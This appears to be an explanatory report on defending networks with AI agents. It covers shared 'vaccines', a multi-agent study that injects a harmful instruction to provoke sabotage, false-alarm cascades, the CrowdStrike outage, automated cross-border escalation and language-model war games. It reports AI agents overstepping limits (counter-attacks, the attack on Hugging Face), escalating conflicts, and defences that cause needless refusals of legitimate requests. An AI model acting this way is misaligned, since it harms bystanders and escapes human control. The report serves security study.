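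### A design for sharing learned defences

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for one agent to learn a defence and pass it to the rest. The design has six layers, from secure hardware at the bottom to a network for sharing defences at the top. Shen, Chang and colleagues have not yet run large-scale experiments on it.

An agent would regularly review its own reasoning, memory and actions. If it found signs of an attack, it would draft a "vaccine", which could be a rule (such as a list of permitted commands) or a small adjustment to the model's internal workings. A simulator would test the vaccine on examples of harmless behaviour and reject it if it blocked more than a set share of them, typically between 1 and 5 per cent. If the vaccine passed, the agent would install it and send it to other agents.

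The message would identify the attack and the vaccine, state the version and expiry time, and carry a digital signature tied to the sender's hardware. Recipients would check the signature before installing anything and monitor afterwards whether the vaccine worked. Checking the signature would stop an outsider from posing as a member, but it wouldn't show that the vaccine was any good. An attacker could mislead a genuine agent into signing a harmful vaccine, which would spread as easily as a useful one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that members might distribute malicious vaccines.

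Different owners could share only some of these vaccines. An adjustment to a model's internal workings suits agents that run the same model, so an organisation with a different model would have to rely on rules. The message identifies an attack by a hash, a short code calculated from the attack's pattern. With an ordinary hash, even a small change to the pattern produces a completely different code, so recipients might not recognise a variant.

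The permitted share of mistakes could also disrupt normal work. At 1 per cent, an agent that takes 1,000 legitimate actions a day could have ten of them blocked, even without an attack. Shen and colleagues have not measured how many legitimate actions their vaccines would block in practice, how quickly agents could produce a vaccine, or how soon attackers would find a way around it.

### The cost of suspicion

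Agents can protect themselves from harmful messages by being more suspicious, but they may then reject legitimate ones. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with seven AI agents running a simulated research laboratory. After work began, the researchers gave one agent a harmful instruction and observed whether the group ended up sabotaging the laboratory.

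The experiments tested two kinds of defence. One added a safety instruction to every agent's prompt. The other, a "memory vaccine", gave every agent a false memory of having handled a different harmful request safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refused the harmful instruction, and an active one, in which it also tried to stop that instruction from spreading.

| Defence | Runs without sabotage |
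|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

The active vaccine cut the number of sabotaged runs from 42 out of 180 to 18 out of 180, partly because agents warned one another. Results differed widely between models, however. GPT-4o-mini avoided sabotage in half its runs both without a defence and with the passive vaccine, and in 86 per cent with the active one.

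To measure cooperation, the researchers gave individual agents six harmless but unusual instructions and counted how many they followed. The defences tended to reduce this number, although not equally for every model. Following such instructions is close to what a defence network needs from its agents, because a warning about a new threat is also unusual, as well as urgent and likely to ask the recipient to interrupt its work. The test does not show how much the defences would harm the laboratory's routine work, because all six instructions were deliberately unusual.

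A defence that makes agents even slightly less cooperative can do more harm than good if most messages are legitimate. Suppose ten of every 1,000 messages are malicious. A defence halves the share of malicious messages that agents obey, from 20 to 10 per cent, but makes them refuse another 10 per cent of legitimate ones. It prevents one harmful action and causes 99 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if that action does more harm than the 99 refusals. An owner could replace these invented numbers with measured ones. One remedy is for agents to be more suspicious only of requests for drastic action, and to read and pass on ordinary warnings freely.

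The models in this experiment, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, are now old, and the results may not hold for newer ones. Lazer and colleagues describe the trade-off as an observed fact in their 2026 survey, but they cite earlier work and do not test it again. The handover experiment by Wu, Ying and colleagues provides some related evidence from a newer model. When DeepSeek V4 Flash inherited only part of an unsafe plan, it did nothing prohibited in 60 trials, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only harmful actions. But it never completed the task safely, and either ran out of time or left the matter unresolved.

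### Owners, costs and people

None of these experiments gives the agents separate owners, which is what makes a coordinated response difficult. In CAGE 4, all five agents share one score, so an agent loses nothing by taking its own machines offline to protect another zone. Agents defending a hospital and a bank would not share a score, so a simple next step would be to give each agent its own and see whether the team still cooperates.

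The penalties for acting are also artificial. KEEP's total penalty for restorations implies that it orders nearly 80 per episode. If the penalty for each were ten points instead of one and KEEP behaved in the same way, its loss would rise from about 190 to about 900. The right penalty depends on whose machine it is and what they were doing with it. Cowpox sets no penalty for mistaken cures, although its designers note that a few cures can crowd out other images and make the agents' conversations monotonous.

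The experiments also lack people. Rice and colleagues built their measuring tools to find out what a human supervisor adds to a trained team, but have so far tested only a scripted supervisor. They found that the simulator discards any order sent to an agent still busy with an earlier action, without reporting an error. When the scripted supervisor held its orders until the agent was free, KEEP's score improved by 25 points and H-MARL Expert's by 28. Against the more destructive attacker, the improvements were 173 and 316 points. A duty manager who orders an agent to reconnect a hospital would likewise need confirmation that the agent had received the order and carried it out.

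## False alarms, overreaction and standing down

A defence network is rarely under attack, so most of the warnings its agents receive are false alarms. A false alarm does limited harm if the other agents count it only once, but it can shut down the whole network if they treat each other's reactions to it as fresh evidence.

### How a few mistakes can disconnect everyone

In the invented example, the 1,000 agents raise about ten false alarms in an ordinary hour. Suppose each agent watches 15 others, picked at random, and disconnects its organisation once two of them have either warned or disconnected. An ordinary hour could then go like this:

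1. Ten agents mistake a harmless program for malware and send warnings.
2. About ten other agents happen to be watching two of those ten, so they disconnect. Some 20 agents have now warned or disconnected.
3. Agents watching any two of the 20 disconnect as well, which brings the total to about 43.
4. The total rises to about 145, then to 670.
5. In the next round, practically everyone else disconnects.

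At 30 seconds a round, this takes two and a half minutes. Nobody has found any sign of an attack since the original ten warnings. The disconnections add no information (their likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1), because each one follows automatically from warnings that agents had already sent. If the agents counted only what other agents had seen for themselves, about ten organisations would still disconnect needlessly, but no others would follow.

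Reactions can also cause symptoms that look like an attack or a fault. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, gives an example from inside one company. An agent mistakes a legitimate surge in traffic for an attack and filters it. Another agent sees the traffic fall and switches off servers that no longer seem necessary. When the first agent lets the traffic through again, too few servers are left to handle it. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional case between companies in 2028, in which each agent does what its owner wanted. A cloud provider fails, its customers' agents all order servers from its competitors, and the competitors' agents mistake the surge in orders for a cyberattack and lock customers out.

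### What a higher threshold gains and loses

Nojiri and colleagues tested how far false alarms would spread in their simulated network of 729 members. With no worm present, 5 per cent of the members falsely reported one to their partners at the same moment. Nearly 75 per cent of members ended up blocking traffic when the threshold was five, but almost none did when it was ten.

These thresholds are measured in severity points. If each report carried three points, as in the main simulation, a member needed two reports to pass a threshold of five and four to pass a threshold of ten. Suppose each member hears from 16 partners and the false reports come from random places. About 19 per cent of members would then receive at least two of the original false reports, but only 0.7 per cent would receive at least four. The 19 per cent would pass the lower threshold and alert their own partners, while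 the 0.7 per cent who passed the higher one would be too few to push many others over it.

A high threshold gives weaker protection when the worm is real. Nojiri and colleagues acknowledge this without measuring it, but their equations allow an estimate. If each member has 16 partners, warnings begin to grow faster than the worm when it has infected about 9 per cent of hosts at a threshold of five, and about 17 per cent at a threshold of ten. Kannan and colleagues found a similar loss of protection in their firewall model. Even so, members would probably soon leave a network in which a 5 per cent error makes 75 per cent of them block traffic.

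### When to stand down

Nojiri and colleagues added a term to their equations for members that remove their blocks. It reduces the share of members on alert, *c*, at a rate of:

*ε(1 − a)c*

Here *a* is the share of infected hosts, and *ε* sets how quickly members stand down. If *ε* is 0.1 per time step, no host is infected and no new warnings arrive, half of the members on alert stand down within about seven steps. If half the hosts are infected, this takes twice as long.

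In the main simulation, the worm peaked after 15 steps, but members went on blocking for nearly 90. Members with no infected hosts stood down fairly soon. Each of the others waited until the owners had repaired all its infected hosts, and probably many members were in this group. If 15 per cent of hosts are infected at random and each member guards eight, about 73 per cent of members have at least one infected host. The network therefore bore the burden of the response for about six times as long as the worm was spreading.

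Shortening the alert would save money after a fast worm, but it would make the scheme even weaker against slow worms. Each member judges only by its own traffic, and a slow worm leaves long quiet periods while it is still spreading.

How long an agent should wait before standing down depends on how often the attacker tries. If a worm tries each organisation at random times, once every ten hours on average, about 90 per cent of hours will pass without an attempt, so one quiet hour is little reason to stand down. An agent that wants only a 1 per cent chance of seeing nothing while the attack continues must wait 4.6 times the average interval, or 46 hours. For a worm that averages one attempt a minute, the same rule gives a wait of less than five minutes.

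Pooling shortens the wait considerably. The 1,000 organisations together receive 100 attempts an hour from the slow worm, so three quiet minutes across the whole network are about as informative as 46 quiet hours at one organisation. This works only if the agents keep counting the attempts they block and the attacker doesn't pause deliberately. Anagnostakis and colleagues cite research on worms that stop spreading once an outbreak has peaked, which leaves infected machines dormant and harder to find.

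Owners may overlook infected machines even when the attacker is not hiding. The Blaster worm was still active on tens of thousands of computers a year after it broke out. According to figures that Anagnostakis and colleagues cite, 73 to 85 per cent of the subnets (small blocks of addresses) infected at that point had not shown up as infected in the original outbreak.

A group of agents can stand down while some of them keep watching for the threat. In the detailed run of COVERAGE, agents in uninfected parts of the network removed their filters soon after the attack ended. A few infected hosts remained, which set off three more responses, each involving fewer agents than the last. The remaining infections did no further harm because some agents were still watching for the worm and could call the others back.

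### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The most expensive example of a defence spreading too fast came from CrowdStrike, an American security company, on 19 July 2024, and involved neither an attack nor a false alarm. CrowdStrike protects its customers' computers with a program called Falcon, to which it regularly sends new rules for recognising attackers' behaviour. That day, it sent Windows computers two rules for detecting misuse of the channels that programs on the same machine use to exchange data.

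CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to one of the rules, which compared 21 values although Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule in March and released four others without trouble. But in all of these, the 21st value was a wildcard that matched anything, so Falcon never had to look it up. The program that checked new rules before release was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule.

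CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of more than 100,000 for every minute it was available. These devices made up less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that ran critical services.

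Recovery took far longer than the withdrawal. Computers that kept crashing as they started could not always stay online long enough to download the corrected file, so staff had to delete the faulty file from some of them by hand. Some staff also had to find a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. The number of Windows sensors (installed copies of Falcon) online was more than 97 per cent of its pre-update level on 24 July and about 99 per cent on 29 July. These figures include sensors on computers that never crashed, so they make the affected computers' recovery look faster than it was.

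A defence network could repeat this mistake with a filter or a "vaccine" that agents write for one another. Withdrawing a faulty filter helps only the organisations that have not yet installed it and those whose machines can still receive messages. An agent should therefore be able to return to its previous settings without outside help. VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity* describes a similar feature that CrowdStrike later added, which detects repeated crashes and switches the program to a safe mode.

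### Releasing a defence in stages

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon's code in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It exempted detection rules from both practices because they had to keep up with attackers. After the outage, it began to release rules in stages too, first to a small test group and then to increasingly larger ones, pausing after each to check for crashes or a surge of false alarms. A CrowdStrike vice president described the new procedure to Congress, SecurityWeek reports. Customers also gained control over when and where they receive new rules, although they lack a rule's protection until they receive it.

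Microsoft now requires security firms in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025).

In the example, suppose the operator sends a new filter to ten organisations, waits 15 minutes, sends it to 100 more, waits another 15 minutes and then sends it to the rest. A filter that crashes every machine would damage only the first ten organisations. But a fault that affects one organisation in 100 has a 90 per cent chance of getting past the first group unnoticed, and a 33 per cent chance of getting past both.

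Staging delays the filter by half an hour for the last 890 organisations. In that time, a threat that doubles every ten minutes would have eight times as many victims, so the operator might shorten the pauses in an emergency and accept a greater risk of faults. Frequent updates also make staging harder. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that CrowdStrike sends out 10 to 12 a day, about one every two hours. If a release takes longer than that to reach everyone, it overlaps with the next, and engineers may struggle to tell which one caused a fault.

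How quickly agents send something out should depend on whether a mistake in it could disable the recipient. They could send a warning to everyone at once if recipients only have to look for something, but they would release in stages any filter that can stop a machine from working. This test is better than moving slowly with code and quickly with everything else. Microsoft takes the slow approach with the kernel drivers of its own security product, testing them for weeks before releasing them in stages. CrowdStrike also separated code from other updates before July 2024, but its faulty update that month went out by the faster route.

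### Breaking the loop

Marking which warnings are first-hand takes almost no time. Each agent would state in its message whether it saw the evidence itself and, if not, whose warning it is passing on. Forty agents repeating one warning would then count as one source. This could slow the response when an agent disconnects because of evidence it isn't allowed to share, since other agents could no longer treat the disconnection as a sign of a threat. A compromised agent could also mark an invented warning as first-hand, so agents would still need other checks.

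In COVERAGE, an agent that suspects an attack asks more agents what they have seen, but it cannot make them send more messages or ask more questions. A false alarm therefore produces extra questions instead of extra warnings. This creates more traffic during a fast outbreak, when the agents need many answers quickly.

A limit on how many members may act at once stops the loop even if the agents misjudge the evidence. Suppose no more than 50 organisations may disconnect automatically in any ten minutes. In the example, the loop would reach this limit in its third round, leaving 950 organisations connected. But if the update really were poisoned and all 1,000 had to disconnect, the last would wait more than three hours unless the operator lifted the limit. An attacker could also use up the limit with false alarms before striking.

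The agents can apply a limit without a central count. When a threat seems dormant, COVERAGE keeps between 2 and 5 per cent of agents watching for it. Each idle agent estimates from its conversations what share of the others are watching, then starts watching with a probability equal to the shortfall from the target. If the target is 4 per cent and only 1 per cent are watching, each idle agent has a 3 per cent chance of starting. About 30 of the 1,000 agents then start watching, whereas a simpler rule might have made all of them start.

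Using varied models protects against many agents making the same mistake at once. If 400 of the 1,000 agents ran one model and all misread a harmless update, more than 99 per cent of the others would be watching at least two of the 400 and would disconnect in the next round. Requiring the two warnings to come from different models would prevent this. However, agents would then have to wait for a second model to detect a real attack, which could take a long time if only one model is good at recognising it. The CrowdStrike outage gives some support for variety, because the faulty update did not affect Mac or Linux computers. An organisation that used a mixture of operating systems could keep part of its work going, although it also had more kinds of machine to maintain.

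### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

An agent with a single threshold may repeatedly disconnect and reconnect. Suppose it disconnects when the probability of an attack rises above 10 per cent and reconnects when the probability falls below that. Two independent warnings raise the probability to 49 per cent, so the agent disconnects. Another agent then looks and finds nothing, which cancels one of the warnings and lowers the probability to 1 per cent, so the first agent reconnects. After one more false alarm, it disconnects again.

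With a lower threshold for stopping, say 0.1 per cent, the agent would stay disconnected until two agents had found nothing. It would then need two new warnings to disconnect again. If each check takes ten minutes, the lower threshold keeps the organisation offline ten minutes longer after a false alarm, but prevents it from switching back and forth.

Automatic expiry limits how long a mistake can last if everybody forgets about it. A real attack may outlast the time limit, so agents could renew a block, but only on fresh first-hand evidence. Otherwise two agents might each renew because the other was still blocking, and neither would ever stop. The expiry times should also differ. If 1,000 organisations reconnected at once, the service would receive a surge of traffic that might itself look like an attack. Spreading the reconnections over an hour would avoid the surge but keep the average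 organisation offline for another 30 minutes.

Goujon, an engineer at IBM France, proposes two safeguards against agents that amplify one another's reactions, which he calls "resonance". His reference model, published in October 2026 without peer review, covers agents inside one large organisation:

- An agent may reverse its previous decision only if doing so improves the result by at least a set amount. This has a similar effect to separate thresholds, because small changes no longer cause a switch.
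- Before a highly critical action, the agent also needs the agreement of the other agents concerned. Goujon's target is to reach agreement within half a second in 95 per cent of cases.

The first rule draws on control theory. A system that switches between several stable ways of operating can become unstable unless it stays in each for long enough on average. In Goujon's worked example, with eight ways of operating and a required improvement of 10 per cent, the average stay is about 12 seconds. He suggests starting values of 30 seconds to five minutes in finance and one to ten seconds in industry. The example's formula doesn't produce all of these values. With its other settings unchanged, a five-minute stay would require an improvement of about 1,000 per cent.

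Goujon acknowledges that nobody has shown that the theory's assumptions hold for AI agents or measured the effect of either safeguard. Reacting too slowly can also make the swings larger, because each correction arrives after the situation has changed. Requiring agreement would not help if the other agents made the same mistake, and it doesn't apply to less critical actions, such as filtering traffic in his example.

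### Halts fixed in advance

Stock markets have a similar loop, in which investors sell because others are selling. US exchanges interrupt it with market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. The levels have been the same since 2013:

| Fall in the index | Halt |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes, if before 3.25 p.m. |
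| 13% | 15 minutes, if before 3.25 p.m. |
| 20% | Rest of the day |

US stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to set levels. Everyone knows the levels beforehand, and no official has to decide during a panic whether the fall is justified. The exchanges halted trading at the first level on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Each time, trading resumed and prices did not fall to the second level that day, though this does not prove that the halts prevented larger falls.

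Fixed halts can also encourage the behaviour they are supposed to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the next halt could trap them, a reaction that was easy to foresee because the two thresholds were so close together.

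A defence network could copy the American rule by suspending automatic disconnections for a fixed time once 50 organisations have disconnected within ten minutes. The agents would keep their hour-long blocks and use the pause to check the first-hand evidence. But a trading halt stops both buyers and sellers, while this pause would not stop an attacker. An attacker could complete a five-minute theft during a 15-minute pause, so the network would need a much shorter one. Owners who know about the limit would also have a reason to disconnect before it is reached. The operator could reduce this incentive by reserving some of the 50 disconnections for organisations with first-hand evidence of an attack.

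## How automated defences can escalate a conflict

When agents treat one another's reactions as evidence of an attack, they can shut down a network whose owners all want the same thing. This feedback loop is more dangerous between two parties that distrust each other. One side's protective action also harms the other, whose system classifies the harm as an attack and responds. The conflict can then start to escalate before anyone has decided to fight.

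No one has publicly disclosed a case of automated defences escalating a conflict between states. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent. The case for concern therefore rests on scenarios, games and legal analysis.

### One exchange, step by step

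Suppose that countries X and Y share a power line and are quarrelling over a border. Criminals rent servers in Y and use them to send false commands to electricity substations in X. The example and its times are invented.

| Time | What happens | Where it does harm | Could a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The false commands reach X's substations | X | No |
| 1 second | X's agent isolates the substations' control network and blocks all traffic from Y, which loses the readings it uses to balance the shared line | X, and slightly in Y | Only through limits set beforehand |
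| 5 seconds | Y's agent classifies the lost readings as an attack and disconnects the line | Both | Yes, if the line can run safely for a few minutes without readings |
| 15 seconds | X's agent links the disconnection to the false commands, traces the servers in Y and disables them | Y | Yes, because the block is already holding |
| 30 seconds | Y's agent detects the intrusion and disables the computers it came from | X | Yes, once Y has cut off the intruder |
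| 10 minutes | Ministers in both countries receive their first briefing | | Yes, but each side has now attacked the other |

Both countries' records would be accurate but misleading, because neither would show the criminals' involvement. X's records would show false commands from Y, followed by a loss of power. Y's would show a sudden loss of data from X, followed by a break-in.

The best time for a person to intervene is before X's agent enters the servers in Y. The agent has already blocked the attack by then, so it does not need to act within seconds. A ten-minute delay would give someone time to telephone Y's control room.

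Requiring proportionate responses would not be enough to stop the exchange. If each system did exactly as much harm as it thought it had suffered, but overestimated that harm by 20 per cent, the tenth reply would do about six times as much harm as the original action. Ten replies at 15 seconds each would take two and a half minutes. If each system made the same overestimate but did only half as much harm as it thought it had suffered, each reply would do 40 per cent less harm than the last and the exchange would die out.

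### Where the harm falls

An agent that blocks traffic at the edge of its own network usually only denies the other side access. The other side may not notice, and if it does, it has little to retaliate for.

Shared infrastructure, such as a power line, an undersea cable or a cloud service, is riskier because the other side suffers part of the damage. It can measure the damage but can't tell from that alone whether anyone intended it.

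Entering the other side's network is the most dangerous response. Even a limited counter-attack uses the same methods as a hostile intrusion, and the other side can't know that it will stop at one server. The agent may also have picked the wrong machine. X's agent might disable a server that a hospital in Y shares with the criminals, and X could not repair it.

An agent can act only within its own network and still harm a neighbouring country. In a smart-grid scenario described by Yazdinejad and colleagues, a defence system detects malicious commands aimed at protection relays, the devices that cut the power when there is a fault. Within milliseconds it isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys. Isolating a substation could disrupt the grid across the border, where people might take the disruption for a hostile act. Conditions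 on both grids would have changed before diplomats could speak to each other.

Yazdinejad and colleagues arrived at this scenario by reasoning, and did not simulate the two grids or estimate how often a neighbour would notice anything. The limits on today's systems also make the danger smaller than the scenario suggests.

### Agents that learn to be aggressive

In the exchange between X and Y, the agents' rules stay the same. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers two states that attack and defend networks with AI agents that learn. The attacking agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get it further into its target, while the defending agent learns that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. Without human oversight and procedures for managing escalation, the two could enter a "conflict spiral" of cyberattacks with real-world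 consequences.

This scenario also comes from reasoning, not a test, and it depends on details that the essay leaves open. An agent that stops learning once deployed can't become more aggressive from day to day. Its owner could also penalise it during training for any action outside the network, or give it no means of taking one.

Some evidence suggests that software can combine attack and defence. In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA held a contest between programs that had to repair their own flaws and exploit their rivals' flaws without human help. The winner, Mayhem, chose which flaws to repair and which rivals to attack. But the rules awarded points for attacking, so the contest doesn't show that a defender would turn aggressive without being rewarded for it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more worrying because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack a bystander.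 However, those agents weren't defending anything, so the attack doesn't show how a defender would behave either.

SIPRI cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for harmful interaction between automated systems. Trading algorithms with different owners reacted to one another, and US share prices collapsed within minutes. This could happen without any of the owners intending it. SIPRI puts the cost at about $1 trillion, although prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon.

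### Language models as national leaders

In an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five language models ran imaginary countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, and that their decisions followed no predictable pattern.

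The same paper reviews a later comparison, which found large differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated conflicts far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were especially aggressive when they played the United States. The paper's own experiment repeated a crisis game with two simple changes to the set-up. These changes substantially reduced escalation, so the tendency to escalate is not a fixed property of language models.

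In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. Threats led to a stronger counter-move more often than to compliance. When both sides had a record of carrying out their threats, the conflict escalated faster instead of settling into deterrence. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew, even under acute pressure. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

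Such games differ greatly from real use. A model that plays a president in a nuclear crisis may be imitating the thrillers and strategy books in its training data, and its decisions harm nobody. The researchers also choose the available actions, which include missile launches, whereas a defending agent's options would be actions such as disconnecting systems and filtering traffic. Twenty-one games are too few to measure how often rare outcomes occur, and all three models had successors by late 2026.

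People might not do much better. While they didn't know who was behind the attack, participants in RAND's exercise favoured an assertive response if it was China. The games give an owner good reason not to rely on a language model to back down once it has classified the other side as hostile, but they provide little evidence of how a real crisis would begin. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war.

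### What international law allows

States agree that international law applies to cyber operations, but not on exactly which ones it prohibits. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) analyses an imaginary AI system called Chaos, which protects one state's government networks and infrastructure. When Chaos fails to block an attack from a second state, it traces the source and disrupts the computers there.

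Blocking the traffic is lawful because it has no effects in the other state. Few states would object if Chaos only traced the attack to collect intelligence. If it disrupted computers or caused limited physical damage, it would probably violate the other state's sovereignty. Serious physical damage would probably be an unlawful use of force, unless the first state was acting in self-defence.

States disagree about what violates sovereignty. France and Iran have suggested that any unauthorised entry into their systems is a violation. New Zealand doesn't count every intrusion, and Britain doesn't recognise a separate rule on sovereignty. A system that responds automatically would have to apply one of these positions, and the state affected by its response might hold another.

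A state is responsible for harm its software causes, even if the software malfunctioned or nobody foresaw the effects, because the rules on force and sovereignty don't depend on intention. Intention does matter for the separate ban on intervention, which covers attempts to coerce another state over matters that state is entitled to decide for itself.

To justify using force in self-defence, a state must have suffered an "armed attack", which most states understand as an operation whose scale and effects match those of a serious physical attack. Its response must then pass three tests, all of which X's counter-attack in the earlier example would fail:

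- *Attribution.* The attack must be the other state's responsibility, both factually and legally. The servers were in Y, but criminals had rented them.
- *Necessity.* Measures without force, including diplomacy, must be unavailable or insufficient. X's block was already working.
- *Proportionality.* The force must be in proportion to the attack. X's agent had no way to judge this, because it didn't know what else ran on the servers.

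Haataja concludes that an automatic counter-attack could be lawful in principle, but that the system would have to make judgements that nobody can fully program, such as whether an event counts as an armed attack, which is partly a political decision. A system that struck first would be harder to justify. If Chaos found another state's malware waiting in a power grid, it could delete the malware, so force would hardly be necessary.

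The law is less clear when no government is involved. Yazdinejad and colleagues expect private infrastructure companies to run most defending agents, while the UN's norms for cyberspace concern the conduct of states. If a company's agent disrupted a neighbouring country's grid without anyone directing it to, the victim might not know whether to complain to the company or its government. During a crisis, it might well assume the government was responsible.

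### How fast containment can calm a conflict

Automatic defence can also make escalation less likely. In the smart-grid scenario, the system isolates the substation to keep failures from spreading. Suppose false commands reach another substation every ten seconds. An agent that contains them within a second limits the damage to one substation, but if a person takes five minutes to approve the action, the commands reach about 30 more. A government with one damaged substation can take a week to find out who was responsible, but if a whole region has no power, the public will probably demand a response much sooner.

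The law also helps, because an attack that does little damage is unlikely to count as an armed attack, and without an armed attack the victim has no right to use force. This argument has no direct experimental support, but it follows from fairly modest assumptions. It justifies rapid containment at home if the action prevents more harm to the owner than it causes the neighbours, but not entering another country's network.

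Some governments may want automatic retaliation anyway. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand", a system that would strike back without human input if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from cyberspace. They expect it to appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. It is meant to deter an attack by making retaliation certain. However, the system would act when it was least able to check its information, so it might mistake a damaged cable for the start of a war. Retaliation also doesn't have to be instant to deter, so a state could instead give several people in different places the authority to order it.

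### Which safeguards would help

A ban on automatic action outside one's own network would have stopped the exchange between X and Y before either broke into the other's computers. A state could adopt such a ban without waiting for an agreement, and it would lose little, because blocking at home often stops the same attack. The main drawback is that blocking isn't always enough, for instance when an attacker floods a country's connections with traffic. Even then, somebody has to establish who owns the source and what else depends on it before acting against it. The ban would not cover actions inside a state's own network that cause disruption abroad.

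Notifications can reduce that problem. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose that operators agree on communication channels and a common vocabulary in advance, and measure how quickly their notices arrive. In the example, X's agent could have told Y's control room: "We have isolated three substations because of false commands. You will lose our readings for ten minutes." Software would have to send the notice, since no person could do it within five seconds. An attacker could forge a notice, or a state could use one to disguise a real attack, so Y would need to verify the sender and inspect the records afterwards.

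An agreed pause would give people time to catch up. After any automatic action that affected the other country, both sides would suspend further cross-border actions for, say, 30 minutes, while continuing to protect their own networks. Even a short pause can interrupt a loop between machines. During the flash crash, a Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in a leading stock-index future for five seconds, and its price then stabilised and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because the pause did not cover them.

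SIPRI recommends using neutral environments to test beforehand how agents from different companies interact. When SIPRI published its essay, no framework required AI companies to do this. Rival states are unlikely to submit their military systems for such tests, but companies could test commercial agents that defend neighbouring grids.

### The US–China incident channel

The nearest thing to a notification system between major powers is a bilateral channel for AI incidents, which the United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements in which both countries promise the channel. The American statement says "SI incidents", after the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also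 agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The US and Chinese governments have published few details about the channel. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was operating.

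VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who suggest different triggers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, thinks one could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would cover the break-ins between X and Y, but Chan's might not apply until much more damage had occurred. Neither would clearly cover the original loss of readings, when a warning would have been most useful. Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents.

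A channel between officials is too slow for an exchange that lasts 30 seconds. It would be most useful ten minutes in, when ministers have to decide whether to go further and one side can explain that its software acted automatically. The other side would have to believe the explanation, and the United States and China had little trust in each other at the end of 2026. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* describes renewed disputes over advanced chips and the treatment of American companies, though the two presidents expected to meet again in December.

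The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. A written version would still not cover a power company's AI agent that disconnects a line, and might not cover a small counter-attack that neither government considers a major operation.
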